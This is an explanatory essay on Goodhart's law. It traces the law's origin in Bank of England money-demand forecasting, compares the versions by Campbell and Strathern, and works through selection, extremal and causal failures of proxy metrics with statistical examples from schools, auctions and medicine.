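# Goodhart's law and the feedback loops that widen the gap between a metric and the value it stands for

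## What Goodhart's law says and where it came from

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks something of value tends to stop doing so once people base decisions on the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent seventeen years at the Bank of England, and it originally concerned the money supply. People have since applied it to exam results, police statistics, hospital targets and machine learning.

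One example is a school experiment from around 1970 in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Outside contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), where he wrote that achievement tests may well be good indicators of what pupils know when teachers are teaching normally, for general competence. Under the contract, a high score might mean only that a child had seen the questions. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test, and by that definition they had succeeded.

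### The Bank of England and the demand for money

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when Britain had been restraining its banks with direct controls more or less continuously since 1939. By then the controls were ceilings on lending. The Bank's officials disliked them because they preserved the banking industry's existing structure and pushed borrowers towards less efficient lenders. Economists were meanwhile arguing over whether the demand for money was predictable. Milton Friedman and the monetarists thought it was, contrary to the Keynesian orthodoxy inside the Bank. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether it was predictable in Britain. He and his colleague Andrew Crockett published their answer in 1970 as *The importance of money*.

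The relation in question links the money people want to hold to their income, to prices and to interest rates. Write D for desired money holdings, Y for real income, P for the price level and r for the interest rate on competing assets. In the form the Bank's economists were using a few years later,

ln D = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r),

with actual holdings closing a fixed share of their distance from D each quarter. The coefficient a₃ should be negative, since people hold less money when other assets pay more. Goodhart and Crockett's estimates looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and for broad money (M3, which adds interest-bearing deposits).

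If the relation held, the authorities could steer the quantity of money by moving interest rates, without rationing lending. The Bank used this as one of its arguments for Competition and Credit Control, a reform it announced in May 1971. By September, the lending ceilings and the cartel through which the big clearing banks fixed the rates they paid to depositors were gone.

Some people at the Bank had seen part of the danger. The 1970 paper warned that old regularities might cease to apply if the authorities changed the "rules of the game". Goodhart (2014) writes in *Competition and Credit Control* that in February 1971 he advised his superiors to watch M1 instead of M3, because the reform would shift M3 by a very uncertain and possibly large amount. He also advised them to consider keeping a power to cap the rates banks could offer for deposits. The Treasury received a muted version of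 the first recommendation and never received the second. It was also given an inference from the old data, that because imposing ceilings had made no detectable difference to M3, there was no reason to expect removing them to make one.

Broad money then grew rapidly. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted the equation to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used it to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten. In eight of those, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the equation still holds. For M1, only two of the ten errors were that large. Over the ten quarters, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

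The contrast between the two aggregates is the best clue to the cause. Under the cartel, the clearing banks had paid a standard two percentage points below the Bank's official rate on deposit accounts. The spread between what banks charged and what they paid had therefore been constant throughout the available data, so no statistical analysis could have revealed what would happen if it changed. After the reform, the banks bid against one another for large deposits. A general rise in interest rates no longer led people to move out of broad money, because it now paid more as well. Several times the deposit rate rose above what the best corporate customers paid on their overdrafts, and some of them borrowed from the banks just to deposit the money again. Each of these "round trips" increased lending and M3 without anybody producing or buying anything.

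The economists Artis and Lewis had a rival explanation. They thought the authorities had let too much money into the economy, so that people were holding more than they wanted. Hacche objected that a general excess should have shown up in M1 too, which seems right. But Hacche's own correction didn't account for all of the error either. It added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large deposits) to the equation, which improved the fit.

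M3 kept some of its meaning. It surged before inflation did, and most British monetarists took that sequence, which ended with inflation peaking at over 25%, as confirmation that broad money was the number to watch. Goodhart accepts the sequence and agrees that the boom was real, though he has always held that much of the growth in M3 was artificial. But the estimated equation that the Bank had meant to use to guide policy certainly failed.

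### The 1975 sentence and the Lucas critique

In 1975 Goodhart gave a paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), describes the years since the reform as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries' equations had also failed, and the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its guide. Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone using it for control. He meant this as a joke, and his later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, describes it as a throwaway line based on some limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis.

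That observation is also a little weaker than it looks, because central banks had tended to choose whichever aggregate had the most stable record up to then. Such a record is usually partly luck, so the aggregate would probably have become less stable anyway. In the British case, the banks wanted market share and the borrowers wanted an easy profit, and no bank was trying to make M3 look good. The regularity failed because the reform had removed the conditions that produced it, which differs from the popular account of people cheating on a target.

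The American economist Robert Lucas made a closely related but much more theoretical argument in 1976. People act on expectations that they form partly from how the government behaves, so a relation estimated under one policy reflects that policy and cannot forecast what will happen under another. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, because Lucas held that economists could still forecast with a model of how rational people would respond to the new policy. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, adds that a small policy change may leave people's behaviour much as it was, because responding may not be worth the trouble. Goodhart himself thinks his law covers the core of Lucas's point and a bit more, since an authority that has set a target may also change its own conduct, or overlook other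 people's, in order to report success.

### Campbell, Hoskin and Strathern

Campbell reached his version by studying social programmes. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "laws", and there are two of them. The indicator becomes less reliable, and the activity it measures also gets worse.

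His police example has both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. An officer could raise it by not recording a complaint until someone had solved the crime, which falsified the statistic but left the treatment of offenders roughly unchanged. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This was worse, because the pursuit of a higher clearance rate had changed how the courts treated people. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

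Campbell limited the claim to the United States, "at least", and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his comparisons bears on the "more … more" form of the law. In Chicago, people distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate precautions against fraud, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives priority to Campbell and treats Goodhart's discovery as independent. The dates allow this, since Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974.

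The best-known wording of the law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability in 1996, had said that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and Strathern took this up a year later in an article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects her line with her remarks on examinations. She argued that once everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the degree does less to tell one student from another.

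The three statements make different claims, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's concerns a relation between two quantities, which fails when someone uses it for control. He didn't claim that anybody cheats or that anything gets worse apart from the forecast. Campbell's is a matter of degree, concerns people under pressure, and includes damage to the activity itself. Strathern's is all or nothing and concerns only the quality of the measure. Steele illustrates Goodhart's law with wedding rings. Couples buy them before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in one year may predict births in the next. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples will marry without them or have children without marrying, and the statistical link will disappear. This fits Goodhart's law exactly, but Campbell's second law doesn't apply because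 nobody has corrupted marriage or parenthood.

### Goal, metric and gap

A *goal*, G, is what a decision-maker wants but usually cannot observe directly, such as what pupils have learned. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy becomes a *metric*, M, when someone bases decisions on it. The *gap* is the difference between the metric's reading and the true level of the goal.

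*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this into a small formal model. A system can be in any of a set of states s, and each state has two numbers, a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). A *regulator*, meaning whoever holds the goal and acts on the metric, cannot see G(s), and so admits only states where M(s) is at or above some threshold c. For example, if a university admits every applicant with at least 80 marks, the university is the regulator, the applicants are the states, and c is 80. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the regulator seeks out or brings about states with a high metric, and here raising c increases it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the resulting failures into four classes, but concede that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their model has no policy regime or economy, and at this stage nobody in it responds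 to the threshold.

The university in this example practises *selection*, which means choosing among existing cases by their metric. It does not change the applicants. *Intervention* means acting on the system so that some variable takes a new value. The difference matters because a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together but does not show why they do.

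A causal diagram shows why ring sales can predict births without affecting them. Each point in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first, with everything else left alone, would change the second. One simple diagram for the wedding rings has an arrow from couples' plans to ring sales and another from couples' plans to births. There is no arrow between ring sales and births, which move together only because they share a cause. Someone who looks at months with low ring sales can therefore use the correlation to predict fewer births a year or so later. But if a government restricts ring sales, they depend on the restriction instead of couples' plans. The arrow from plans to sales is removed, and births do not change.

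The gap between a metric M and its goal G can widen in two ways. M may overstate G by more than it used to, so that M − G grows (this needs both on the same scale). Or M may carry less information about G, making it harder to tell a high G from a low one; a weaker correlation is the usual sign. Suppose three pupils have true attainment of 40, 50 and 60, and an accurate test gives them those marks. If coaching adds 15 marks to each, the test overstates every pupil's attainment by 15 but still ranks them correctly. If an examiner instead gives all three 50, the average mark is still right, but the marks no longer distinguish the pupils. Strathern's degree class example is a loss of information, which can happen without anyone inflating marks. In Texarkana there was probably some of both, since the coached scores were too high and would also have depended on which answers a child happened to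 remember.

Such failures have five proposed explanations, which may compete or combine. On the selection account, a regulator who picks the highest scores also picks the cases where the metric errs upwards, so the metric overstates how well the selected cases meet the goal, even though no underlying relation has changed. On the intervention account, the regulator's own action breaks the causal link that made the metric informative. On the incentive account, other people with their own goals change their behaviour because the metric is now used to decide something they care about. On a fourth account, the metric already differed systematically from the goal before anyone optimised it, and using it for decisions carried that error into the results. On the feedback account, decisions alter the data used to calculate the metric's next values, so an error can reinforce itself and may even look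 like confirmation.

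## Why picking the highest scores overstates the goal

In the selection account, picking high scores overstates the goal if the metric contains some error, even without gaming or intervention. At the university with the 80-mark threshold, a mark depends partly on attainment and partly on luck, such as which topics came up that day. The luck cancels out over all applicants, but not among those who scored 80 or more, because good luck lifted some applicants above the threshold and bad luck kept others below it. The admitted students' marks therefore exceed their attainment on average, even though the exam was fair to everyone.

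Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional Goodhart*. They consider it the most fundamental of their four classes because it is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it hardly seems to be what Goodhart was talking about.

### The arithmetic of selection

Write the metric as the goal plus an error,

M = G + X,

where the noise X averages zero and is independent of G. Suppose that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let μ be the average goal. Someone who knows only that a case has the score m should then expect its goal to be

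E[G | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ), where k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)).

The variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The factor k is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting G from M. This slope equals the covariance of G and M divided by var(M). Since the noise is independent of the goal, the covariance is var(G), and var(M) is the sum in the denominator. For normal variables, the line gives the exact expected value of G for each value of M.

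Here k is the share of the metric's spread that comes from the goal, and the expected goal is the average plus k times the score's distance from the average. If marks average 60, and attainment and luck contribute equally to their spread, k is one half. An applicant with 80 marks then has an expected attainment of 70, and an applicant with 90 has one of 75. The mark exceeds expected attainment by 10 for the first applicant and by 15 for the second.

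Suppose the goal and the noise each have mean zero and variance one, and a regulator picks the highest scorer from a pool of 100. The metric's variance is two, so its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is √2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation one averages 2.51, according to the table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The winner's score therefore averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. On average, half of that score comes from the goal and half from the noise. For a pool of 10,000, the 2.51 becomes 3.85.

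| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's expected goal | Gap | Highest goal in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected goal by almost a full point, but it raises the score by 1.9, so half of the apparent improvement is luck. The last column gives what a perfect metric would have found. In every row the regulator gets about 71% of that, which is also the correlation between metric and goal (0.71). These figures assume that very large errors are as rare as in a bell curve, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that heavier-tailed errors would change the advice on how hard to optimise.

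Selection also weakens the correlation between score and goal among the cases selected. It is 0.71 across the whole pool but about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because their scores lie close together while their goal values are still spread out. A university that checked whether entrance marks predicted the later results of the students it admitted could easily conclude that the exam had stopped working, even though the exam had not changed.

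### Regression to the mean and the two curses

Statisticians have long known this effect as regression to the mean. People or firms picked for an extreme result tend to be closer to the average when measured again. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) describes Kelley's equation, which pulls a score back towards its group's average, and complains that economists who did not know it have attributed regression to the mean to economic causes, citing Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* as an example. The "sophomore slump" in sport, a poor season after an outstanding one, also needs no special explanation.

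In auctions, a version of this effect is called the winner's curse. When several firms bid for a contract, each estimates the cost of the work, and the lowest bid probably comes from a firm that estimated too low. That firm wins the contract and may well lose money on it.

The optimizer's curse is the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate it in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever acts on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

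Real options differ in value, and the optimizer's curse weakens as the differences grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

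The overestimate is largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the "curse" is that the estimate is too optimistic, and the decision may still be good. The overestimate therefore matters less to a regulator who only needs to choose a policy than to one who has to set a budget or who reports the winner's score as evidence that the policy is working.

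### Small schools at the top and the bottom

American school ratings around 2000 show how large the effect can be. From 1997, North Carolina publicly recognized each year the 25 schools whose pupils had improved most, on average, since the previous spring. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, examined how much of such an improvement lasts. The median American elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade, so a few unusually talented or unruly children could change a grade's average substantially.

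They tested for noise by comparing each year's change in a school's result with the next year's change. If results were pure noise, a fall would usually follow a lucky year, and the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade gains in mathematics it was −0.45, which implies that about 90% of the variance in the changes was temporary.

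Noise from temporary factors made up 56% of the variance in average gains among the smallest fifth of schools and 34% among the largest fifth. In the formula above, k was about 0.44 for the small schools and 0.66 for the large ones, so a small school's result needed more shrinking. The state ranked the schools without shrinking their results. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools appeared in the top 25 at least once, making them 23 times as likely to appear there as the largest schools.

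Small schools were also common among the worst performers, which would be unlikely if they were simply better. North Carolina sent assistance teams to its worst performers, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%. Some of the temporary variation in scores reflected real changes in learning, since a disruptive pupil reduces what a class learns that year. But those changes are still noise if the goal is to find schools that will keep teaching well.

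Wainer and Harris Zwerling found the same pattern in Pennsylvania, where they ranked 1,662 schools by fifth-grade reading scores. The smallest 3% of schools accounted for six of the top 50, about four times as many as chance would give, but also for nine of the bottom 50. Overall, school size made almost no difference to fifth-grade scores, and in the eleventh grade pupils at larger schools did better. By the time of the study, the Gates Foundation, which had given about $1.7 billion to education projects by 2001, had been promoting small schools nationally. One argument for doing so was how often small schools appeared among the top performers. Wainer blames the whole policy on this misreading of the league tables. He is right that it was a misreading, but his explanation of the policy is probably too simple, because there were other arguments for small schools.

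### When extreme cases follow different rules

So far, the metric has had the same relationship to the goal at high scores as at ordinary ones. When that relationship changes at high scores, Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure *extremal Goodhart*. The regulator learned the relationship from ordinary cases, but selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those. They distinguish two ways this can happen.

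One is *model insufficiency*, where a single rule holds everywhere but the regulator has learned only a rough version of it. Suppose that pupils who revise for x hours a week gain x − 0.02x² points, and that a school has only seen pupils who revise for up to five hours. In that range the gain is always within half a point of x, a difference that ordinary variation between pupils would hide, so the school reasonably concludes that each hour adds a point. If it then awards a scholarship to the pupil who revises most, and that pupil does 25 hours, the school will expect a gain of 25 points, but the actual gain will be 12.5. More data on pupils who revise for up to five hours would improve the school's estimate only slowly, because the curve is almost straight in that range.

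The other is a *change of regime*, where the rule itself is different beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. Readings may predict storm damage very well up to that limit, but beyond it a given reading goes with more damage than the earlier record would suggest. Unlike a lucky exam mark, the gauge's reading is too low, so extremal errors do not always make the selected cases look better than they are. The rule can also change while the instrument works properly. For example, wind speed has one relation to height near the ground and a different one above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so someone who had learned the lower relation perfectly would still mispredict wind speeds above that layer.

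Garrabrant has also given an abstract example in which a limit on what is possible eventually overrides a real correlation. Suppose the metric M and the goal G are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is, say, 0.7. Suppose also that combinations outside a circle of radius 3 around the average cannot exist, and remove them. A case with a metric of 1 still has an expected goal of about 0.7, as the correlation predicts. But because every remaining case must satisfy M² + G² < 9, a case with a metric of 2.9 cannot have a goal above 0.77, whereas the correlation alone would predict 2.03.

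The expected goal in this example rises with the metric to a peak of roughly 1.25, at a metric of about 2.1, then falls to about 0.5 at a metric of 2.9. A regulator who draws a few dozen cases and keeps the one with the highest metric will usually end up near the peak, but with a hundred thousand draws the highest metric will usually be near 2.9. As the number of draws grows further, the winner's metric approaches 3 and its goal approaches zero. The correlation among ordinary cases shows almost no sign of this decline, because only two or three in every hundred of the original combinations lay outside the circle.

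This differs from regressional Goodhart, and the difference matters for any remedy. More searching always found a better winner without the circle, even though the winner was not as good as its score, but with the circle the regulator would have done better to stop searching.

### Whether a Bayesian can correct for it

A regulator who understands this can allow for it. Smith and Winkler recommend that the analyst start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, combine it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by the corrected figures. In the worked example, this means halving each score. A regulator who picks the best of 100 will then expect a goal of 1.77, which matches the average result.

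The correction still holds after selection because the regulator chose by looking at the scores, which the corrected estimate already takes into account. Learning that a candidate came first therefore gives no further information about how well that candidate meets the goal.

The regulator "loses nothing" only in the sense that it is no longer disappointed on average. Its winner still has an expected goal of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the best candidate in the pool, because shrinking can't add information that the metric lacks. If the noise is equally large for every candidate, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the regulator picks the same candidate as before.

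When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can improve the choice. In a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents printed on the lid. One estimate is exact, at 50. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so picking the highest estimate yields five fewer coins than picking the exact one.

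Shrinkage leads to the right choice even for someone who does not know what the boxes contain. The nine noisy estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. Hardly any of the spread can come from the coins, so k is only about 0.07. The estimate of 60 shrinks to 49.4, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more extreme case, in which the metric is either the goal plus 10 or the goal minus 10, with equal odds, and the goal has a standard deviation of one. A score of −8 then almost certainly means a goal of 2, and a score of 9 a goal of −1. Someone who works this out can find the best candidate in the whole pool, while someone who takes the highest score is choosing only from the half that got the plus.

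There is also good practical evidence for the method. Kane and Staiger combined several years of each school's scores, giving earlier years more weight where a single year was less reliable. This is equivalent to the Bayesian estimate when the variables are normally distributed. The combined scores more than doubled the share of variance they could forecast one or two years ahead, compared with one year's scores. Simple averages over several years achieved more than half of that gain.

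Schools are a favourable case, however, because they produce new scores every year and the number of pupils tested shows how much sampling noise to expect. A single round of scores shows only the total, var(G) + var(X), and not how it divides. Suppose the regulator in the worked example observes the total variance of two correctly but attributes two thirds of it to the goal instead of half. From the best of 100 it will expect 2.36 and get 1.77. From the best of 10,000 it will expect 3.63 and get 2.72. The gap between what it expects and what it gets grows from 0.59 to 0.91 as the search widens.

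Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The argument assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of the hypotheses it includes is true, an assumption known as *realizability*. If none of them is true, a Bayesian may repeatedly see estimates turn out too high and never learn to lower them. Demski thinks that *calibration*, which means comparing past estimates with outcomes and adjusting until estimates at each level are right on average, does more to counter regressional Goodhart. Calibration needs a supply of outcomes, which is available for schools but not for a one-off investment.

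Calibration helps much less against extremal Goodhart, because extreme values are rare and nobody has a record of outcomes for them. In principle, a Bayesian who knew about the circle in Garrabrant's example could still choose a case with a metric near 2.1 and ignore the one at 2.9. But suppose the regulator has seen only a hundred ordinary cases, all inside the circle. Even if there were no boundary, all hundred would fall inside the circle about one time in eleven, so the data favour the boundary only weakly. The regulator's expectation at 2.9 should then depend mostly on how plausible it thought a boundary was beforehand. *AISC team report*, a research group's account of the same problem, makes the general point that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions with plenty of data, so the decision depends heavily on prior beliefs about how far to trust the metric.

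Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the corrected estimates become a metric once the regulator ranks options by them, so the option that comes first is likely to be one for which the prior was too favorable. Outcomes will eventually reveal such an error for ordinary options, but if an option is unlike anything tried before, the regulator may discover the error only after choosing it.

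## How acting on a metric breaks its causal link to the goal

A regulator who intervenes instead of selecting may change how the metric relates to the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure *causal Goodhart*. In their example, a company surveys the wind across a region and builds windmills where the readings are highest. The readings are the metric, and the power the windmills will produce is the goal. A few windmills may produce as much power as forecast, but many built close together will slow the wind and produce less than the survey indicated.

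Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this kind of failure can happen without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the relationship. The company may know exactly how wind speed determines power, and its survey may have been accurate. They also write that the failure can come from a mistake about causes or a lack of foresight. These claims are consistent if the company understood the wind as it was before construction but did not work out how construction would change it.

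How the causal link breaks depends on whether the regulator acts on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, an intermediary that connects them, or the metric itself.

### Acting on a shared cause

As in the diagram for the wedding rings, a variable X has one arrow to the goal G and another to the metric M, which are otherwise unconnected. (X stood for noise in the earlier formula, but here it is the shared cause.) Let

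G = X + U and M = X + V,

where X and the noises U and V are independent, average zero and have a variance of one. G and M then each have a variance of two. Their covariance is the variance of X, which is one, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. If all three variables are normal, the best estimate of a case's goal is half its score.

Now the regulator sets X to 2 in every case. The average metric and the average goal both rise from zero to 2, but the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero, because cases now differ only in U and V, which are independent. A case that scores 3 and a case that scores 1 both have an expected goal of 2. The old rule of halving the score would predict 1.5 and 0.5.

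The regulator has still done well. To reach an expected goal value of 2 by selection alone, it would have needed a case with a score of 4, and only about one case in 430 scores that high. But it can no longer use the metric to make further choices. If it now picks the highest scorer out of 100, the winner's score will average about 4.5, but its goal value will still average 2.

The correlation disappears because X now has the same value in every case, whether that value is high or low. If the variance of X is v, the correlation is v/(v + 1). Adding 2 to every case's X leaves v at 1 and the correlation at 0.5. Also halving the differences in X between cases reduces v to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.2.

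This qualifies another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, in which pupils take two tests whose scores are correlated and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. The two researchers expect the correlation to fall. It will fall if the training brings the weaker test-takers closer to the others, but it will stay the same if the training helps everyone equally, and rise if the training mostly helps pupils who were already good at tests. Manheim and Garrabrant also warn that an extreme intervention may do less good than a moderate one. That can't happen in the equations above, where a higher X always means a higher average goal. It does happen with the windmills, and it could easily happen in a school where test practice took time away from the subjects themselves.

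### Acting on an intermediary or on the metric itself

A goal (G) can affect a metric (M) through an intermediary (X). For example, a school wants its pupils to understand history. Their understanding shapes their exam essays, which determine their marks. If the school gives all of them the same model essay to memorise, their understanding no longer affects what they write. Marks rise while understanding stays the same, and a high mark no longer indicates that a pupil understands history.

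The regulator can also set the metric directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*. They imagine a teacher, acting as the regulator, who changes pupils' grades. If the teacher changes only some of them, the grades keep part of their value as evidence. (A teacher with separate aims would belong to their adversarial class.) The government that restricted the sale of wedding rings also manipulated a metric in this sense. Setting the metric helps the goal only if the metric is one of the goal's causes (an arrow from M to G).

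The table compares the three interventions. All variables start with an average of zero. In the intermediary case, G and the noise added at each step along the chain each have a variance of one. The last row uses the same equations as the shared-cause case.

| What the regulator sets to 2 | Correlation before | Average metric after | Average goal after | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
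| Intermediary | 0.58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Metric | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | None, as every score is 2 |

The average metric rises by the same amount in every row, so a regulator who watches only the metric cannot tell whether the goal has moved.

### Choosing high scores or producing them

Garrabrant has proposed testing for causal Goodhart by checking whether it goes away when the regulator looks for cases that already have a high metric instead of producing them. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, E[G | M = 2] is the expected goal of a case that happens to score 2, and E[G | do(M = 2)] is the expected goal of a case whose score someone has set to 2. In the shared-cause equations, the first is 1 and the second is 0. Picking the best of several algorithms by their results on test inputs avoids causal Goodhart, because picking an algorithm does not change how it performs.

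The test compares expected values of the goal. A drop in correlation can't replace this test, because selection alone can cause such a drop, as it did among the top 1% of scorers.

A regulator can also assume the wrong causal diagram without intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such mistakes and argue that they lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart under selection.

The regulator may overlook *a shared cause*, believing that the metric and the goal are directly connected when X drives both. Halving the score still gives a good estimate of the goal across the whole pool. But if the regulator chooses within a group that all have the same X, such as one class of pupils with identical coaching, the scores carry no information about the goal. The correlation is zero, as it was after the intervention on X, although the regulator has changed nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant liken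 this to extremal Goodhart, because a different rule holds inside the group.

A regulator may overlook an intermediate step between the goal and the metric, which adds a second source of noise. In the chain used for the table, the best estimate of the goal is a third of the score, but a regulator who doesn't know about the extra step will estimate half. Given a score of 3, that regulator will expect a goal of 1.5, when the average is 1. This is regressional Goodhart, with the goal falling further below the score than the regulator allowed for.

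Exam marks may depend on a cause the regulator ignored, such as private tutoring, as well as on attainment. If the effect of tutoring is distributed much like the luck the regulator already allowed for, it just adds noise. But if a few pupils have had a great deal of tutoring and most have had none, the very highest marks will come largely from tutored pupils, and a rule learned from ordinary marks will fail at that extreme, a case of extremal Goodhart.

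### Whether a complete diagram would prevent it

Mateusz disputes the claim that a regulator can understand everything and still fail in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Mateusz argues that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding how the intervention, the goal and the measurement are causally related. Causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, meaning which variables there are and which ones cause which. One example is Alzheimer's disease, where drug developers targeted amyloid plaques in the brain that may be only a symptom.

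A regulator can end up with the wrong causal structure in several ways. The structure may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right and then gone out of date. Or it would have stayed right if the regulator had not intervened, but the regulator failed to include the effects of its own action, as in the windmill example. Mateusz argues that, strictly, an intervention cannot break a causal diagram, and only appears to when the diagram has left something out. A diagram with an arrow from the number of windmills to the wind speed would have been true both before and after construction.

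That seems right about the windmills, but it doesn't address the shared-cause case, where the regulator can know every equation, set X to 2 on purpose and still lose the metric as a guide. Much of this dispute is about what counts as a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal. Mateusz would not count this case, because Mateusz's definition requires both that the result fell short of expectations and that the regulator, on finding out why, would have acted differently.

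Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a machine learning model that learns from data without taking account of their causal structure ends up with a metric that departs from the goal. They diagram three causal structures, which include the variables the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden ones. The structures are a shared cause, or confounder; a new one they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascade adapted from earlier work. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator already has a metric and goes wrong by acting on it, whereas here the metric can be misaligned because of how the model learned it.

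### How easily people and programs avoid the error

Garrabrant did not think causal Goodhart was much of a practical danger. He wrote that people often avoid the naive version, and that the examples that came to mind sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. He couldn't think of a good example from AI, where he expected such errors to be either irrelevant or easy to avoid. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues instead that people fail to get causality right even in fairly simple policy systems, and that the harm may become obvious only after a long delay.

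Medicine has the best evidence, because doctors often treat a marker in the hope of preventing a disease. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. An increase of one standard deviation goes with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62). *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) tested whether HDL was the cause by using genes that raise it. Chance determines which version of a gene a child inherits from a parent, so a gene that affects only HDL works rather like a randomised intervention on the metric.

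When the same increase in HDL came from a set of 14 common gene variants, the odds ratio for heart attack was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.26. That range allows for some protection, but not as much as the observed correlation suggested. A rarer variant raised HDL enough to predict a 13% lower risk, but its carriers had essentially the same risk as everyone else. The method could detect a real cause, since genes that raise LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, increased heart attack risk by at least as much as the observed correlation implied.

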